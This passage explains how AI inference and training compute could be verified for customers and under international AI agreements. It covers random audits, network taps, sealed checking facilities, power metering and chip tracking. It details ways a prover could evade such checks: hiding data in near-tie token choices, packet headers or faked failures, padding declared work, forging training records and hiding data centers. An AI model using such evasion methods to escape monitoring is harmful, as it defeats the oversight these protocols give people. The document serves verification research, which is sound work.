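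Lim and Yong give figures for a much weaker test. When they proved an answer from Llama-2-70B, they divided the computation into 163 chunks, always checked the two that touch the prompt and the answer, and checked three of the other 161 at random. If one of those 161 is false, an audit has a 1.9 percent chance of finding it. The chance of finding the fault at least once reaches 50 percent after 37 audits of answers with the same fault, and 95 percent after 160.

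Requests count as separate audits only if each has its own random draw. Lim and Yong can combine 12 requests into one proof, which takes less than a sixth of the time needed for 12 separate proofs. But the 12 requests then share one random draw, so they count as one audit, and a company that multiplied its detection rate by 12 would overstate it.

Audits must also cover the customers the provider cheats. If a provider knows that hospitals check its answers and schools don't, it can use the cheaper model only for schools, and the hospitals' audits won't detect it. The auditor in *IMMACULATE* avoids this by sending queries that look like any other user's.

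False alarms accumulate over many checks, as they do in audits of training. A method that rejected none of 3,000 honest answers in testing could still have a false alarm rate as high as 0.1 percent. In the example above, where the auditor checks 100 answers a day, that rate would produce a false alarm every ten days on average.

Auditing a small sample of answers is unlikely to catch a provider that cheats only once. *TensorCommitments* gives the example of a hospital that sends a patient's data to a cloud provider and gets back a diagnosis. If someone bribes the provider to falsify that one diagnosis, an auditor who checks one answer in 10,000 almost certainly won't check it. A later audit of other patients' reports won't reveal the fraud either, because those reports weren't falsified.

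If the hospital knows that a diagnosis matters, it can have someone it trusts who has the weights rerun the whole answer. This check doesn't depend on luck, and it takes relatively little computing time because it needs only a single pass. If the weights are secret, the hospital would need a full cryptographic proof from the provider. Even a complete rerun leaves some doubt where two words had almost equal scores, because different chips may rank them differently even when the provider is honest.

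Sometimes the hospital learns only years later that a diagnosis mattered. With *CommitLLM* or the path test, it can check the answer only if the provider has kept the activations. A *TOPLOC* fingerprint for a 1,000-token reply is about 8 kilobytes, so the hospital can store it with the patient's file. Anyone who still has the same weights can then check the answer by rerunning it.

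## How could states use it to check an AI agreement?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would worry most about computations that the other never mentions, whereas a hospital that doubts a diagnosis or a customer who pays for training already knows what to check. A prover's commitment covers only the computations the prover declares, so it can't reveal any others.

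*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into four parts. The verifier has to establish that declared work produced the declared results, that this work followed the rules, that the known data centers did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centers. Recomputing random steps helps check declared work, but finding undeclared work takes other evidence.

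*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Cankaya makes worst-case assumptions about both sides. The prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the agreement in secret, and the verifier is another such alliance that wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. Cankaya considers a prover hardest to detect when it uses a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign.

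Neither side can trust chips the other made. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change adds no circuits and is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for inspecting nuclear warheads. According to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The draft therefore has each side rely on its own processors and connects them with optical parts that both can inspect.

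### Committing to everything on the cable

In this design a device on the network cable makes the commitment, so the prover can't choose what to include. The device, called a network tap, copies the data that passes through the cable and hashes it. For a single chatbot request, the process goes like this:

1. The request enters a monitored group of servers over an optical fiber, and the answer leaves the same way.
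2. The tap hashes the passing data in groups of packets and sends the hashes to both parties, who store them and note when they arrived.
3. The prover keeps the data and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of hashes contains.
4. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed facility inside the prover's data center.
5. The prover supplies the matching data, the manifest entries and whatever is needed to repeat the computation, such as the weights, the software versions and the batch size.
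6. Several small computer clusters in the facility check the data against the hashes, rerun the computation and test whether it followed the rules.
7. If the clusters agree, a short verdict leaves the facility.

The tap hashes every byte without interpreting it, so it treats a secret conversation the same as a software update. The hashes also exist before the verifier picks any of them. The prover could also commit to the manifest, which would protect it in the same way.

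The prover must be sure that the verifier's tap sends out only hashes. An optical splitter, which is little more than fused strands of glass, gives the prover a copy of the tap's output to compare with hashes it computes itself. But a malicious tap could hide information in the timing or color of its light. The prover therefore uses its own equipment to convert the signal to electricity and back to light, and chooses when to send it on. Another splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the hashes haven't changed.

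The sealed facility needs at least three clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should share as little hardware and software as possible, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. Each party can rerun the computation on a fast commercial chip, even if it doesn't trust that chip. A small, simple processor sends the inputs to the fast chip and compares the result with the output the prover claimed. The fast chip never receives the claimed output, so it can't fake a match even if it has been sabotaged.

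If the clusters find no violation, the verdict may contain only the hashes the verifier asked about. If they find one, it could point to the hashes of the suspicious data. The verdict has to be short because the verifier's cluster handles the prover's secrets and could hide some of them in a longer message. The cluster can also leak information by deliberately malfunctioning. If it gives a wrong result whenever a certain bit of the model's weights is 1, the resulting disagreement reveals that bit. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will accept before they suspect an attack.

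The sealed facility would be unnecessary if the prover could supply zero-knowledge proofs instead. Cankaya calculates that 100 graphics chips, in a fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day at the speed of zkLLM; newer proof systems are faster. A day without a failed proof would show with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules.

### When a challenge fails

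A challenge can go wrong in three ways:

| What happens | Possible causes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The prover can't supply the data, or the data don't match the hash | The prover lost, deleted or altered the record | The prover fails the challenge |
| The rerun gives a different output | The prover ran something else or described the computation falsely, or there was a technical fault | The parties investigate |
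| The clusters reach different verdicts | One cluster is faulty, or someone has tampered with it | No verdict leaves the facility, and the parties investigate |

Only missing or mismatched data counts as a failure without further inquiry. The other two outcomes raise what Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A mismatch looks the same whether the prover cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software mishandled an unusual case. The audit won't deter cheating if the prover can blame every mismatch on a malfunction. But the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation, a danger Cankaya compares to the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

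Cankaya proposes that the parties first test the system to learn which false alarms are typical, and that they agree on a series of steps for resolving a mismatch. Each step would disclose more than the last, and the final one would attribute the mismatch to error or malice. The draft leaves the design of these steps open because it is partly a political question.

Hardware faults may be rare enough for a verifier to distinguish them from widespread falsification. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found between one and thirty memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At the higher rate, 100,000 devices would have about 26 errors a year among trillions of records. The studies date from 2011 and 2015, so today's AI chips may behave differently. After a mismatch, the verifier could draw a second random sample. An honest prover with a few dozen bad records would almost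 certainly pass, while one that had falsified 0.1 percent of its records would usually fail a sample of 3,200. But a prover that had falsified only one important record would also pass the second sample, and could still blame the mismatch on a hardware fault.

### Stopping the results from leaving

In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues described a more detailed version of the capture device, designed for the links between a data center and the outside world. It is meant to make a hidden computation useless by keeping the results from getting out unnoticed, though it can't stop the computation from running.

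A sender can hide messages in a packet's header or in the gaps between packets, so recording the visible data isn't enough. The device also fills the free header fields with random bits from the joint coin flip described earlier and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. It hashes only the packets' contents, which the prover must store.

For a data center with 100,000 graphics chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage as follows:

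```
100,000 × 2,000 tokens/s × 200 bytes  =  40 gigabytes per second
                                      ≈  1,260 petabytes per year
```

Each token takes 200 bytes because providers often send tokens to users one at a time, each wrapped in its own labels and punctuation. Hashing every token separately would add 200 petabytes of hashes a year. Storing the 1,260 petabytes would take 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At €500 per drive, they would cost €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

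That figure leaves out the hashes, backups, servers and electricity. At $20 per terabyte per month, the cloud price used earlier for training records, storing a full year of data would cost about $25 million a month. But the prover could keep only the tokens, at about three bytes each, and rebuild the wrapping when the verifier asks for it, which would reduce the 1,260 petabytes to about 19. If the device hashed 100 packets at a time, the hashes would shrink from 200 petabytes to 2, and the verifier could no longer guess single tokens from their hashes.

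The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. If the verifier accepts small differences when it reruns an answer, the prover can sometimes choose between two tokens with nearly equal scores and use these choices to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaks about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could send 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making inference reproducible to the bit would close this channel, and DeepSeek's work suggests that a developer can do this at scale.

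The prover can also hide information in faked breakdowns. A cluster of that size might have 96 real hardware failures a day. If each one cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the stopping point can convey 13 bits, or about a kilobit a day in total. That is far too little to transmit a model but enough for a password.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, makes this kind of leak the thing to measure. A device controlled by the verifier records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The verifier regularly picks an output at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. In information theory, the unexplained part of a token is

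```
log2(1 / p) bits
```

where p is the probability that the permitted computation gives to that token. A token with a probability of 99 percent has room for about 0.015 bits of hidden information, and one with a probability of 50 percent has room for one bit. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry 17 bits. The prover could do the recomputation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could do it inside one that the prover controls. The proposal also considers zero-knowledge proofs.

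Random checks catch large leaks much more reliably than small ones. To send a one-terabyte model out of the 200,000-chip cluster in two weeks, at 17 bits per replaced token, the prover would have to replace about one token in a thousand. If the verifier checked 3,200 random tokens from those two weeks, it would find at least one replacement about 95 percent of the time. To send a one-gigabyte file, the prover would have to replace one token in a million, and the same audit would catch it 0.3 percent of the time. A gigabyte is too small for a frontier model, but it could hold a large collection of stolen documents or the designs for a weapon.

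These designs suit inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, so mostly text and files cross the boundary around them. In a large training run, chips throughout the cluster constantly exchange gradients, so the verifier has to either draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap its internal links. Those links are fast enough that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive within ten seconds, according to Baker and colleagues, and the verifier would have to sample the traffic instead of storing it all.

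### Accounting for the chips' time

Some hidden work is worth doing even if only a few bits of its output leave the data center, so the verifier also wants evidence that the chips had no time for it. The verifier estimates how much computation the data center did and checks whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

The simplest check is to compare the hours the chips ran with the hours the declared work needed. But software rarely uses a chip's full speed, and the verifier doesn't know how efficient the prover's software is. Suppose the verifier assumes it reaches 40 percent of the maximum. If the prover secretly reaches 50 percent, it finishes the declared work in four-fifths of the time and can use the rest for hidden work. If the verifier assumes 50 percent to be safe, an honest prover that reaches only 40 percent can't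 account for a fifth of its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest provers improve their software, perhaps with compensation, and also monitoring physical signs such as the pattern of power use.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much a power meter reveals when the prover is trying to hide work. They used Nvidia's A100 chip. A 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. A prover can therefore run its declared work on numbers that take little energy, let the verifier believe that the work took more, and spend the difference on hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity:

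```
hidden work ≤ 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16
```

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when idle. The result is expressed as a multiple of the declared-format work the chip could do in the whole period. It can exceed 1 because the chip does 8-bit operations at twice the speed, so the remaining 58 percent of the time is also enough for 1.16. This upper limit assumes the prover has every advantage at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising the total energy above what honest work could explain.

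The limit falls to 0.34 if the verifier reruns the declared work and measures the energy. If the hidden work also resembles the parts of a real language model that the researchers measured, the limit falls to 0.071, and ruling out the lowest idle power lowers it to 0.059. But the verifier must know the chip's clock speed to reach these figures, and no deployable method can measure that yet. Without knowing the clock speed, a verifier who reruns the work still faces a limit of about 1.

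All these measurements come from single chips, and Kimpson and colleagues don't extend them to a whole facility. If the lowest figure held for 100,000 chips, it would still leave room for hidden work equal to what 5,900 chips can do. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months, so even that figure would not rule out a large hidden project.

Cankaya suggests another check, which leaves a hidden program no memory to run in. The verifier fills a machine's free memory with random data, then asks for random pieces of it under a tight deadline. A machine that had deleted some of the data to make room couldn't fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere in time. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would interrupt normal work for tens of minutes.

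### Declared work that never ran

Compute accounting gives the prover a reason to invent work. If it needs to explain a million chip-hours used on a secret model, it can declare the same amount of harmless work. It might claim to have run the same job twice, or submit a program full of pointless calculations that it never carried out. Recomputation may not expose this, because it shows only that the declared program produces the declared result, not that the prover ran it at the time on those chips.

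A dishonest training program can even contain its own answer. Suppose the prover hides a finished set of weights in what it calls training data, and writes a program that copies them into the model. Every segment reproduces exactly, although no training took place. Baker and colleagues would require the program to have the form of real training:

```
W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g1, ..., gi)
```

W(i) is the weights before update i, each g is a batch's gradient, and u is the optimizer's update rule. The verifier could limit u to a short program, perhaps under 10,000 characters, so that nobody can hide a model in it. The verifier could also compute the gradients with its own code.

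Further constraints could limit what a prover can invent. The starting weights and the order of the data should be verifiably random, which defeats forgeries that depend on a carefully arranged sequence. A model should have memorized its most recent training data better than other data, and its performance should improve with training at about the usual rate. To catch padded workloads, the verifier can look for duplicates and have a compiler or an AI model search the code for unused calculations, which Baker and colleagues consider the hardest of these tricks to detect. Researchers have tested only some of the constraints, and nobody has proved that together they rule out every forgery.

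Recomputation and compute accounting also depend on each other. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work really ran, which a power meter can't confirm. A forged record is less plausible if the accounting shows that the prover had no spare chips to prepare it.

### Hidden data centers, stored secrets and guards

A state could evade these checks by building a secret data center, because the verifier can't install taps and power meters in a building it doesn't know about. An operator could also copy a model out of a monitored facility and run it elsewhere. The gateway would record the copy as it left, but the verifier would learn nothing about what happened to it afterward.

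Baker and colleagues propose tracking AI chips from the factory until their destruction, with inspectors checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips. This is easier for new chips than for the millions already sold. Satellite images can help find large data centers, although a state could put one underground or underwater. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers may be more effective, because large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation. Smaller hidden clusters will also become dangerous as developers learn to train capable models with less computation.

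Long storage also creates a privacy risk, because the records may include medical questions or classified documents. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping data for only a few days, or letting large customers keep their own. The verifier could also choose a random sample of the hashes soon after they arrive, so the prover has to keep only the matching data. This is safe as long as the prover finishes the work before it learns which hashes were chosen. But Cankaya wants to keep records for later checks, because a cheater can't predict what future software will detect. Deleting most of the data after a few days protects privacy but weakens that deterrent.

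The protocol also depends on physical security. Cankaya assumes that guards, cameras or sensors continuously monitor who enters the data center, check the cables to the taps and the outer perimeter, and watch for suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors would take randomly chosen optical parts to a laboratory. A single unnoticed cable would let the prover bypass the tap. Bribed guards could help either side, so Cankaya proposes teams of people with different backgrounds who watch one another. Nuclear arms control has precedents for such access, in which the host country's representatives accompany the inspectors at all times.

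Even good security won't block every signal that a computer can send through radio waves or power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep hidden channels below about a kilobit per second. At that rate, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same rate is enough for nearly 60 tokens of text per second, so a prover could still hold a secret conversation with a forbidden model.

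The sealed facility needs much stricter protection because leaking even a few bits to the verifier could matter. It might fill only three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data center. But if every data center has its own sealed facility, a leak could happen in many places.

### What exists so far

Many of the parts are already in use for other purposes. The German stock exchange uses 60 network devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. Researchers at Rice University programmed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packets. Weapons inspectors have had systems that analyze a warhead's radiation in isolation and report only whether it passes. For AI, Cankaya has reproduced a chip's exact rounding in software for a model with 4 billion parameters, and the engineering company Amodo Design has run first tests of filling memory with random data.

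No one has built any of the complete systems. Cankaya and colleagues call their gateway conceptual. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about 8,000 times too slow for the 40 gigabytes a second in their own example, although existing hardware for the separate parts is much faster. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The ICML proposal includes only a plan for a prototype. No one has shown that the sealed facility with its three clusters withstands an attack by a government. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the technical methods until there is much more research and testing.

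None of these works names a government that has adopted such a scheme, and the latest is from November 2026. The treaty rules in Cankaya's draft are hypothetical examples. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state that needs to act quickly could start with interviews and whistleblower programs, which need no new technology.
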